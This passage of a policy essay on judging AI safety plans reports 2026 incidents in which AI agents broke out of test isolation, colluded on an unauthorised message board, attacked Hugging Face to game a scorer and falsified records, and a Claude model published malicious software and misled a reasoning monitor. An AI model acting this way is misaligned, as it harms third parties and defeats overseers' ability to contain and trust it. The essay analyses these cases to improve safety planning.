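Supporters of a ban can reply that it would have to halt development near that level anyway, because AI that can do research as well as people could quickly lead to superintelligence. If they are right, a ban would prevent more concentration of power than its name suggests. But governments would still have today's AI, which is good enough to help them watch their citizens, and the ban would need an enforcer with considerable power. A plan built on a ban could probably do less about shared access, since nobody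 would have models far beyond everyone else's. It would still need checks on the enforcer and rules for how governments and armies use the AI that remains legal.

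## Loss of control, and whether three kinds of risk are enough

A safety plan has to deal with AI that disobeys, as well as with people who could use obedient AI soldiers to stage a coup. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts disobedience as loss of control only if people have "no clear path to regaining control", so an agent that breaks a rule and is then switched off doesn't qualify. *SysAdmin* (2026) uses the same criterion and adds that loss of control requires both the ability to resist people and a tendency to use it.

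### What a plan needs besides a training method

A plan against loss of control usually starts with a method for training AI to behave. Every developer capable of building dangerous AI has to use the method, and some may not want to. The Singapore Consensus notes that people could also lose control because somebody deliberately releases a highly independent AI system. Even a perfect training method wouldn't help against that person, so the plan also needs laws, security for model weights and a way to deal with an AI that is already loose.

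Developers also need evidence that the method worked on the specific model they are about to use. That evidence may be wrong, so they must monitor the model both inside the company and after release. Whoever notices a problem needs the authority to stop the model, because a night-shift engineer who needs a vice-president's approval to pause an expensive training run will probably let it continue until morning.

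Stopping the model may not be enough, because it could already have stolen passwords or altered other software. The company needs clean backups and a way to rebuild its systems without the AI's help. Hospitals and power companies that come to depend on AI would need to be able to run without it for a while, because otherwise nobody would dare to switch it off.

### Why passing a test proves little

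AI models may behave differently when they can tell that somebody is testing them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. Amodei similarly argues that a flaw in a model's motives that arises in training might not show up in testing or small-scale use, because models display different personalities in different circumstances.

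Suppose 10% of new models have a dangerous flaw and sound models always pass the tests. If the tests catch 90% of flawed models, a model that passes has about a 1% chance of being flawed. If most flawed models behave well whenever they detect a test, so that the tests catch only 20% of flawed models, that chance is about 8%, only slightly lower than the 10% before testing.

This can happen even if a model isn't deceptive, because testers may never have put it in the situation where it behaves badly, as two leading developers found out in 2026.

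### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, running them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It meant to keep the agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task, away from the internet and from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around these restrictions and broke into the systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face.

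OpenAI let METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

The agents were trying to pass a test, and many had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack didn't help them, because OpenAI's scorer didn't make the check they were trying to get past. Some agents refused to join the attack and called it unethical. One hesitated, then went ahead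 when another agent told it to.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. One of its teams saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

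OpenAI already had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A safety plan could include that rule almost word for word.

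METR's account is independent but limited. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. They didn't examine OpenAI's planned fixes. They also found small falsifications by the AIs under investigation in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, so anyone who investigates a future incident will have to allow for records that such AIs have edited.

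### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic judged this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

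After a longer investigation, Anthropic was less reassuring. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, it still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

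The company also found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed and that went undetected for about seven months. A letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress had already criticised Anthropic because the earliest incident it had described by then, from April, went undetected for about three months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it. This time, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

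The first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The rate was low because models rarely had both a task they couldn't complete as intended and an open connection that nobody knew about. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic might have learned very little from running ten times as many ordinary tests. The company says its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

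Only some kinds of monitoring would have helped. Anthropic found that its new monitors for blocking actions in real time reliably catch such behaviour. Another new monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards for sabotage and recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning misled the monitor into treating the environment as simulated. A plan that relies on one AI to watch another should include some checks that don't depend on what the watched AI writes.

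### What the incidents show about takeover

None of these cases was a loss of control in the Singapore Consensus's sense, since the companies stopped the models and began repairs. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their tasks, worked together or tried to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents did work together and tamper with records, but they did so to pass a test. They also lacked the protections of a public product. OpenAI later found that its usual ChatGPT setup could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test.

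So the incidents are good evidence that leading developers can't yet be trusted to contain their agents or to notice quickly when containment fails, but poor evidence that AI systems want to take over or could defeat people who were ready for them. If a company needs weeks to discover that its agents have attacked someone, its ability to switch them off does less to limit the harm than it appears.

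According to an old argument, AI trained on many different tasks might learn to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. Amodei thinks this argument is too vague to be treated as proof of doom. In his view, models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from their training and don't single-mindedly pursue one goal. OpenAI's agents partly fit both accounts. They collected passwords and administrator access because these were useful for a test score, as the old argument predicts, but some of them refused. Amodei's own worry is more modest. He thinks AI that is intelligent, persistent and hard to control is dangerous even if nobody can predict what it will do.

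Anthropic raised its overall estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### The sceptics' case

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long argued that large language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, and that intelligence doesn't make a system want to dominate anyone. If he is right about language models, a takeover is probably much further away than Amodei thinks. He may well be right about domination too, but that is less comforting now that OpenAI's agents have done serious harm without any apparent wish to dominate.

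In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt a new technology and to trust it with important work. During that time, people can control AI with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs. Companies have a commercial reason to use these methods, since a system nobody can control is a bad product. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient than restrict who may build AI, partly because such restrictions concentrate power.

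The 2026 incidents support them in one respect, since ordinary security would have prevented much of the harm. Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. But the companies had strong reasons to take these precautions and didn't. They were also using the models internally before customers could adopt them, so a long delay between invention and widespread use gives little protection against an accident at the developer.

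Research hasn't settled how great the risk of loss of control is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews evaluations of abilities and behaviours that could contribute to loss of control, and finds only weak support for such scenarios. It attributes this to immature evaluation methods and warns against concluding that the risk is low. Sceptics can fairly reply that weak evidence is a poor basis for a worldwide ban.

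A planner can include monitoring, isolation and the authority to stop a run without winning this argument, because sceptics favour most of these too. The disagreement matters much more for drastic measures, such as halting AI development for twenty years. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor would see little reason for such a halt, so a plan that depends on one has to persuade governments that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong.

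### Losing influence without a rebellion

BlueDot found that even the best lists of AI risks largely overlooked what could still go wrong if every AI obeyed, no terrorist got help from one and nobody attempted a coup. Its main examples are gradual disempowerment and the "intelligence curse".

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. The first is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, protesting and choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and to create culture and pass it on. If AI can do all of this, the systems will no longer need people. Deliberate steering then becomes weaker too, because a government that doesn't need its citizens has less reason to listen to them.

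Loss of control could happen through a series of sensible decisions. A bank lets AI approve loans because it makes fewer mistakes, and its competitors follow. The regulator can't read a million decisions a day, so it buys an AI to supervise them. Legislators use AI to draft the regulator's rules. People could overrule the AI at any point, but they would usually be wrong to do so, and after twenty years hardly anyone would know how.

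When one part of society fails people, another part can usually correct it. For example, voters can tax companies that stop paying wages. Kulveit and colleagues fear that these corrections would fail together, because the companies would have more money for lobbying and AI might produce much of the news and entertainment that shapes what voters want. BlueDot met the same difficulty when it tried to break gradual loss of control into steps, since the systems that are supposed to keep things on track fail as well. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose their influence over the future even if no AI schemes against them.

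Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine focus on the motives of powerful people and institutions in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They start from the comparison with oil-rich states that Jones borrows. They expect companies to replace staff from the bottom up. A firm first stops hiring graduates, then does without middle managers, and eventually has little use for its executives. With each step, companies and governments have less reason to invest in people's education and health. Drago and Laine don't think this is inevitable, since Norway became rich from oil and still looks after its citizens. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that countries should strengthen theirs before AI takes over most of the work.

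A good objection is that obedient AI could warn people. If everyone has an excellent adviser, citizens should see what is coming and vote to prevent it. This makes a slow, unnoticed decline less likely, but the advisers may be unable to change the incentives. A company that keeps its human staff could lose customers to one that doesn't, even if both understand where this leads. Similarly, a country that slows automation might fall behind its rivals. People would need enforceable agreements as well as good advice.

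Both arguments also assume that AI will eventually do nearly all the work people are paid for, and nobody knows whether it will. If many jobs still need people, workers keep some bargaining power and the danger is much smaller.

The Singapore Consensus treats gradual disempowerment as a form of loss of control. That definition is reasonable, but a planner who adopts it could easily overlook gradual disempowerment. Monitors that look for disobedient AI would raise no alarm, because every system would be working as instructed. Rules against coups might not help either, since there may be no ruler. Even a chief executive who wanted to keep human staff could lose the job to one who didn't. To address gradual disempowerment, the plan would need other measures, such as giving citizens a lasting share in the ownership of AI companies, requiring that humans make certain public decisions, and regularly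 measuring how much income and influence ordinary people still have.

### War between great powers

AI could also cause a war. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) lists this risk beside misuse and loss of control because powerful AI could upset the international balance of power and trigger military escalation.

BlueDot's three categories don't reliably cover wars provoked by AI development. A group of democracies could build obedient AI, keep it away from terrorists and place it under strict legal checks, and still provoke a war. A nuclear-armed rival that expects to be at their mercy within two years might bomb their data centres, and the conflict could escalate and kill hundreds of millions of people. If the rival used ordinary missiles, nobody would have misused AI. The democracies would still be democratic, and their AI would never have disobeyed.

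An AI safety plan can't be expected to end war, since great powers were a danger to each other long before AI, and diplomats and armies already work on the problem. But it should at least include actions to offset any danger it adds. A plan to win a decisive lead should explain why rivals would tolerate it, for example because the leaders have made credible promises to share its benefits and limit its military use. A plan that relies on threats of sabotage needs agreed limits and emergency communication, so that one side doesn't mistake a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of an invasion.

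### The welfare of AI systems

Carlsmith warns that AI systems themselves might also be harmed. The scale could be enormous, since Amodei expects that the computing resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it.

Planners tend to put AI welfare last. Bowman's goals include some work on it, but when Greenblatt summarised them in a comment on *The Checklist*, he left that work out because it "seemed less central". That is understandable if the immediate danger is human extinction. It is also uncertain whether AI systems can suffer at all.

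Some precautions are still worth taking despite this uncertainty, particularly those that cost little. A plan could fund research into which systems might have experiences that matter morally, and make someone at each company responsible for acting on the results. It could also ask companies to keep the weights of models they retire, so that people who know more can later try to right any wrongs done to those models. More demanding measures, such as giving AI systems legal rights, can wait for better evidence, as long as nobody makes the current arrangements permanent in the meantime.

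### How others divide the risks

Bengio and colleagues, whose report draws on more than 100 experts, divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) uses five categories. The table shows where each danger fits in these schemes and in BlueDot's *What makes a good AI safety plan*.

| Danger | BlueDot | Bengio and colleagues | Amodei |
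|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists or criminals use AI | Misuse | Malicious use | Misuse for destruction |
| AI acts against human wishes | Loss of control | Malfunctions | Autonomy risks |
| People use AI to seize power | Authoritarianism | No section of its own | Misuse for seizing power |
| AI replaces people's work | Not listed | Systemic risks | Economic disruption |
| People lose autonomy by relying on AI | Not listed | Systemic risks | Perhaps indirect effects |
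| Great powers go to war over AI | Not listed | No section of its own | No category of its own |
| AI systems suffer | Not listed | No section of its own | No category of its own |

Some of the gaps are stronger evidence against BlueDot's list than others. Bengio and colleagues deliberately limited their report to risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capabilities, and they make no policy recommendations. They may consider a danger important and still leave it to others. Their report has no section on concentration of power, but this is weak evidence against BlueDot's list, which sets out what a plan should deal with. The economic row is stronger evidence, because both of the other schemes include a danger that BlueDot leaves out.

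Amodei's fifth category, indirect effects, covers anything destabilising that follows from very rapid change. He also says there may be risks he hasn't considered. He is honest to include such an open category, but a planner can't assign anyone to prevent "indirect effects" without first saying which effects they mean.

### Whether "at a minimum" is right

BlueDot wants a plan to cover its three risks "at a minimum". A risk belongs on such a list if a plan could deal with everything else and still end badly because it left that one out. All three risks meet this test. For example, monitoring AI agents won't stop a president from using obedient agents to stay in office, and checks on the president won't stop a terrorist from misusing AI.

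Gradual disempowerment passes the same test, at least for a plan meant to last beyond the first few years of powerful AI. War passes it for any plan that changes the balance of power between states, and the welfare of AI systems passes it if they can suffer. The qualifier "at a minimum" is therefore justified, and a reader who treats the three categories as complete will approve plans that should fail.

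BlueDot could add the missing categories, but it found when it tried to build a plan from the bottom up that long lists make it harder to set priorities. It might be better to add a single question to the checklist: if nobody breaks the law and every AI does as it is told, how would this plan still go wrong? Someone planning for a national AI project would probably have to answer that it could lead to war. Someone whose plan spreads obedient AI throughout the economy would have to explain why anyone will still listen to people who no longer have work they could refuse to do.

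## When protection against one risk worsens another

A plan with a measure for every risk can still be bad, because a measure that reduces one risk may increase another. The most important conflict is over how many people should control powerful AI. Misuse becomes easier if many people control it, but if only a few do, they can more easily rule everyone else.

Suppose each group with access to a dangerous model has a 1 in 10,000 chance (an invented figure) of using it for a catastrophic attack. If ten groups have access, the chance of an attack is about 0.1%. If 10,000 do, it is about 63%, and if a million do, an attack is practically certain. If only one group had access, an attack would be very unlikely, but nobody else would have AI good enough to stop that group from taking power.

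Concentration can also make accidents worse. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that while a government can gain control at its people's expense, everyone can also lose control at once. It cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs, so a fault in one company's models could affect many customers at the same time.

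A plan with one measure for each risk can therefore do more harm than good. In an example with invented numbers, misuse, a seizure of power and loss of control each have a 10% chance of happening and are independent, so the chance of avoiding all three is 72.9%. The plan bans open-weight models, which halves the risk of misuse, and merges all AI companies into a national project, which halves the risk of loss of control. It also has courts supervise the project, which should halve the risk of a seizure. If the measures had no side effects, the chance of avoiding all three would rise to 85.7%. But the ban and the merger leave the project without rivals, which triples the risk of a seizure, and the courts' supervision doesn't reduce that risk because they can't find outside experts to tell them what the project's AI is doing. The chance of avoiding all three instead falls from 72.9% to 63.2%.

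### Five measures and three risks

The table gives the likely effects of five common proposals.

| Measure | Misuse | Authoritarian concentration of power | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banning open-weight models | Falls, because developers can monitor users and withdraw a model | Rises, because a few companies and governments decide who gets the best AI | Unclear: fewer people can run a dangerous agent, but fewer can study models for flaws |
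| A single national or international project | Probably falls, because thieves have fewer places to steal weights from | Rises, because no rival can expose or resist the project | Unclear: companies stop racing each other, but a country outside the project may race harder |
| Monitoring all large compute | Falls for models that need a lot of compute, but hardly for small ones | Rises if monitors can see what everyone is doing, falls if they uncover secret projects | Falls, because inspectors can find and stop forbidden training runs |
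| Wide distribution of strong models | Rises at first, but may fall later if defenders use the models well | Falls, because more people can expose or resist a would-be ruler | Probably rises, because more people have to keep their AI under control |
| Models that refuse orders from their own operators | Falls, because a malicious operator gets no help | Falls if the model refuses to help with a coup, rises if its developer alone decides what it refuses | Rises if the model also refuses correction or shutdown |

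*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research papers, finds that the central disagreement over open weights is how much centralised control over AI is justified, and that technical answers are still missing. One paper it quotes argues that open weights protect people if a company reverses its strategy. For example, a hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep using it after the developer changes its terms.

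Monitoring tends to start with a respectable purpose. All but two of the surveillance and prediction systems discussed in *From Democracies to Autocracies* were explicitly justified on grounds of public safety or law enforcement. Centralised systems suit authoritarian use because fewer institutions can veto it. But decentralised systems can be hard to dismantle because nobody is clearly responsible for the whole, as with one American network of number-plate cameras used by neighbourhoods, businesses and police forces.

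Whoever trains a model to refuse orders can also change what it refuses, so the main question is who writes the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, treat it as a form of central control when developers trust a model, but not its users, to make safety decisions. A model might also be better at judging whether a request is malicious if it could read the person's search history, which gives developers a safety reason to collect more private data.

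### Bostrom's case for strong control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, he imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks people have avoided drawing a black ball so far through luck rather than particular care.

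Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from preparing illegal acts, the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

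Reducing the number of people who want to cause such destruction would help little. Bostrom suggests that halving it might cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5% or 10%. A new weapon might take one attacker or thousands to devastate the world, and halving the number of willing attackers matters only if the number needed falls in a narrow range. He concludes that a general solution requires extremely effective policing within countries and strong governance between them.

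Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears cameras and microphones. AI reviews the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output.

He doesn't recommend building this. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false, and he doesn't say whether such control would do more good than harm. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a captured world government might never let anyone try an alternative. Even a system kept on standby would risk what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

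Waiting is also dangerous, because governments would need years to build such a system and might get only days of warning. Bostrom adds that a careful project begun in calm times could even reduce the risk of totalitarianism, if frightened governments would otherwise build a worse one in a crisis.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis supports stronger control, but only in proportion to how likely the hypothesis is. It also doesn't require the people in control to be legitimate. Bostrom notes that the hypothesis would allow one superpower to impose stability on everyone else. A plan that did this might prevent devastation and still fail BlueDot's test on authoritarianism.

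### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor call the conflict between central control and wider access inescapable, and they mostly favour access. They oppose nonproliferation, their term for using export controls, licences or bans on open weights to limit who can obtain powerful AI. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so they expect enforcement to become increasingly draconian. Restrictions would also leave many applications dependent on the same few models. They compare this to the 2000s, when worms spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

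Their preferred alternative is resilience, meaning society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Much of what they propose, such as warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and a strong free press, helps whatever AI turns out to be. They admit that other proposals, including open models and competition between regulators, might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course. That is sensible for regulators, because a legislature can change their powers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it.

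In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions can give defenders time to prepare. But they think restrictions provide a few months at most, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They want anyone who proposes restrictions to say where the restrictions would stop. The US government once tried to limit encryption software and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

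Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that governments have neglected resilience. Building it requires legislators, agencies and many local organisations to act, whereas a president can act alone to restrict a few companies. If a planner gives up restrictions in favour of resilience and nobody then funds it, the planner will have neither.

Their disagreement with Bostrom depends partly on whether there are attacks that no affordable defence can stop. If making a devastating disease requires rare materials and practical skill, suppliers and laboratories can block most attempts without anyone watching the whole population. Bostrom himself suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that people wouldn't own the machines. If one person could make such a disease at home with ordinary equipment, resilience would probably not be enough.

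### One Western project or several

Some people want Western countries to merge their efforts to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) discusses how a merger would affect racing, security and power.

Merging Western AI companies would end the racing between them, but Forethought points out that regulation could also slow them down, and that competitors sometimes scrutinise each other's systems or publish safety work to look more responsible. Pooling compute might give the United States a longer lead over China, and so more time to pause at a critical moment, but China might pool its own compute in response. Politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it harder to pause.

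The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the government, but it would be a more tempting target. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined.

A merger would more clearly increase the concentration of power. No competitor would have both the expertise and the motive to expose a secret loyalty in the project's models, and the project would have little commercial reason to share its best models. The government could let many companies adapt and sell those models, and could forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But such rules are easier to abandon than competition, because competing companies have to sell good models to survive. Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because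 it would concentrate power, but stresses that this is very uncertain.

Someone who thinks alignment is very hard could reasonably disagree. To use invented numbers again, if each of five projects has an independent 5% chance of building an AI that escapes control, there is about a 23% chance that at least one does. A single project with the same 5% risk would be much safer in that respect, and its bureaucracy might slow progress enough to allow more safety work. But its risk might be higher than 5% if its leaders felt they had to beat China.

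Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines a joint project between governments to build AGI. Such a project could stop one country from dominating the rest. But if the governments running it abused their power together, there might be nobody outside the project with comparable AI to oppose them. Forethought describes the series as closer to work in progress than its usual publications.

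### Control shared among several parties

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin suggests a way to slow AI in an emergency without giving any one government control of the shutdown. He wants the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI hardware would keep running only if three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, all signed their approval every week. The signatures would work for every device or none, so governments couldn't quietly exempt their armies.

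The number of signatures required matters. Suppose, for illustration, that a faction has a 10% chance of capturing each body, independently of the others. If all three must sign, the faction has a 0.1% chance of capturing all of them, which would let it keep the hardware running whatever anyone else wants, and a 27% chance of capturing at least one, which would let it threaten to shut everything down. If two signatures were enough, it would need to capture two bodies to do either, and the chance of that is 2.8%.

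Sharing control this way removes much of the conflict between being able to stop dangerous AI and trusting one government with that ability. It does little to control how people use AI while it is running. The three bodies couldn't stop a president's automated army without also switching off everyone else's industrial AI. Buterin deliberately exempts consumer hardware, so misuse of small models would continue.

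*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes sharing control more broadly. Public, private and open-source AI developers would compete under independent oversight bodies that can demand evidence, and any decision-making authority people give to AI would have a time limit. Competition would leave people with alternatives if one developer abused its position, but the overseers would have more developers to watch.

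### Verification that reveals only compliance

Bostrom proposes "structured transparency" to make surveillance less dangerous. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. If the idea were applied to AI, a data centre might prove that it had trained nothing above a treaty's limit without revealing what it had trained. Cryptographers already have methods, called zero-knowledge proofs, for proving a statement true without disclosing anything else. Bostrom thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to such a system, but he does not say how likely anyone is to build one that works.

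If it did work, countries could check each other's compute without stealing trade secrets or reading private data. They would still have to find undeclared chips and agree on who sets the limit, since a government could choose a limit that stopped only its rivals.

This approach works better for measuring quantities than for judging intentions. A meter can measure how much computing a company did, but someone or something usually has to read a question about a virus to judge whether it comes from a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. Monitoring for misuse will therefore remain more intrusive than monitoring large training runs.

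### Defensive technology

Buterin's main idea, d/acc, is to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers without giving more power to a central authority. His examples include air filtering, more secure software, and vaccines that any modern hospital could make from published instructions. He argues that free societies do best when defence is easy, because easy attacks leave people in constant danger until someone offers to protect them and stays in charge permanently.

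Defensive technology removes the conflict for some threats. Clean indoor air protects people from an airborne disease whether a terrorist, a careless laboratory or a rogue AI released it, and installing filters gives nobody power over others. Defensive technology does much less to stop a ruler who already controls the army. It may also arrive too late or be too weak. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* objects that during very rapid progress, a small lead in intelligence could give a very large advantage in attack.

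Because Buterin takes short timelines seriously, he also considers the hardware scheme and legal liability. He suggests, for example, making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give them a strong reason to secure their computers and laboratories without requiring officials to decide who may use AI. But he acknowledges that liability wouldn't restrain militaries, and he calls both measures stopgaps. He expects a task that needs a supercomputer today to run on a laptop in about five years. So even a plan built on defensive technology may need some central control until the defences are ready.

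### Judging the measures together

To judge coverage, a planner has to estimate every risk with all the measures in place. The estimates can show that a plan would be better without one of its measures. Suppose the planner in the earlier example drops the national project but keeps the ban on open weights and court supervision. The ban alone raises the risk of a seizure from 10% to 15%, but rival companies employ experts who can advise the courts, so supervision now works and halves the risk to 7.5%. The risk of misuse is still 5%, and the risk of loss of control returns to 10%. The chance of a good outcome is 79.1%, compared with 63.2% for the original plan, even though the new plan has no measure aimed at loss of control.

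Narayanan and Kapoor would distrust these percentages because they think there is no sound basis for estimating the probability of AI catastrophes. A planner who agrees can still write down whether each measure raises or lowers each risk, and which other measures it depends on. From this alone, the planner could have noticed that the courts needed outside experts and that the merger would leave none.

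The planner should also specify when each restriction ends and who decides that. For example, companies that sell closed models would profit from keeping a ban on open weights, so they shouldn't decide whether defences are good enough to lift it.

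## What it means for a plan to be feasible

BlueDot Impact considers a plan feasible if it is reasonably plausible that people can carry it out. Its check questions include whether money, talent and political support are available and whether the plan accounts for competition. It helps to consider these obstacles separately, because a plan that lacks money needs different changes from one that every company wants to sabotage.

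### Technical, economic and political obstacles

Take a treaty under which the United States and China stop their largest training runs and inspect each other's data centres. The treaty is technically feasible if inspectors can tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one. It is economically feasible if somebody can pay for the inspectors, the equipment and the lost business. It is politically feasible if both governments would sign it and keep to it after a change of leader.

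Technical feasibility depends on what people know at the time. *Feasibility Four Ways* (Hamlin, 2017) gives the example of space flight, which was out of reach in the early twentieth century although no law of physics forbade it. So if a plan needs a way to verify a treaty and nobody has invented one, the plan can include inventing it.

Hamlin also warns against judging actions one at a time, since actions that are feasible individually may not be feasible together. For example, an agency with 200 engineers might be able to inspect every large data centre or test every new model, but not both.

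Political obstacles are harder to assess because they consist largely of what people want. When a president says a treaty is impossible, he may mean only that he doesn't want one.

### "Cannot" and "will not"

In *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, Brennan and Southwood (2007) imagine a father who is too lazy to get up on Saturday morning and watch his daughter's hockey match. He almost certainly won't go, but nothing prevents him, so it would be odd to call it infeasible. But a person with no medical training can't perform brain surgery however hard they try. Brennan and Southwood conclude that an action is feasible if the agent would have a reasonable chance of success if they tried. By this definition, a company that could stop a training run this afternoon can feasibly pause, even if it is 99% likely to carry on.

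*Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012) distinguishes two tests. The first rules out anything that conflicts with a hard constraint, such as logic or a law of nature. The second compares options by how likely each is to succeed if the actor tries it, given softer constraints such as the economy, existing institutions and culture. Almost every AI safety plan passes the first test, so planners mostly need the second.

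Whether a plan is feasible also depends on whose plan it is. Lawford-Smith's *Understanding Political Feasibility* treats other people's motivation as a constraint on what an agent can achieve, but not the agent's own. Kim Jong-un could easily let North Koreans leave, but Australia would find it hard to take them in because he won't let them go. Similarly, the claim that the leading companies would never agree to a pause is a useful warning to a campaigner, but a poor excuse from the chief executive of a leading company, who is one of the people refusing.

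The philosopher David Estlund argues that unwillingness is no excuse. In his example, Bill is able to take out his garbage but can't bring himself to do it. Estlund thinks Bill is still required to, and would be even if every human being shared his reluctance. But in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, Estlund (2011) calls an institutional proposal worthless if it ignores how people will behave. These positions are compatible, because a company may have a duty to pause and a planner may still be foolish to rely on it doing so.

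Some philosophers think this treatment of motivation is too strict. *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* objects that if we assume an agent tries, we ignore whatever stops people from trying. In *The feasibility issue*, Southwood describes a champion swimmer whose phobia of jellyfish is so severe that he cannot even try to save someone drowning among harmless ones. It seems strange to say that the rescue is feasible for him. *Motivational limitations on the demands of justice* makes a related argument about people who try in good faith to overcome their reluctance and fail.

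A company may be unable to carry out a plan even when its chief executive supports it. Suppose she wants to pause AI development, but her board would replace her within a week. She can order the pause, but it won't last. A planner who calls the company "unwilling" would miss a possible remedy, which is to change who can dismiss her and for what reasons.

High cost is also different from infeasibility. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that, after meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, Donald Trump said he was open to reasonable AI rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". His objection is about cost rather than feasibility. Southwood points out that even an extremely costly option can deserve consideration when the alternatives cost more.

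### Actions that nobody in particular can take

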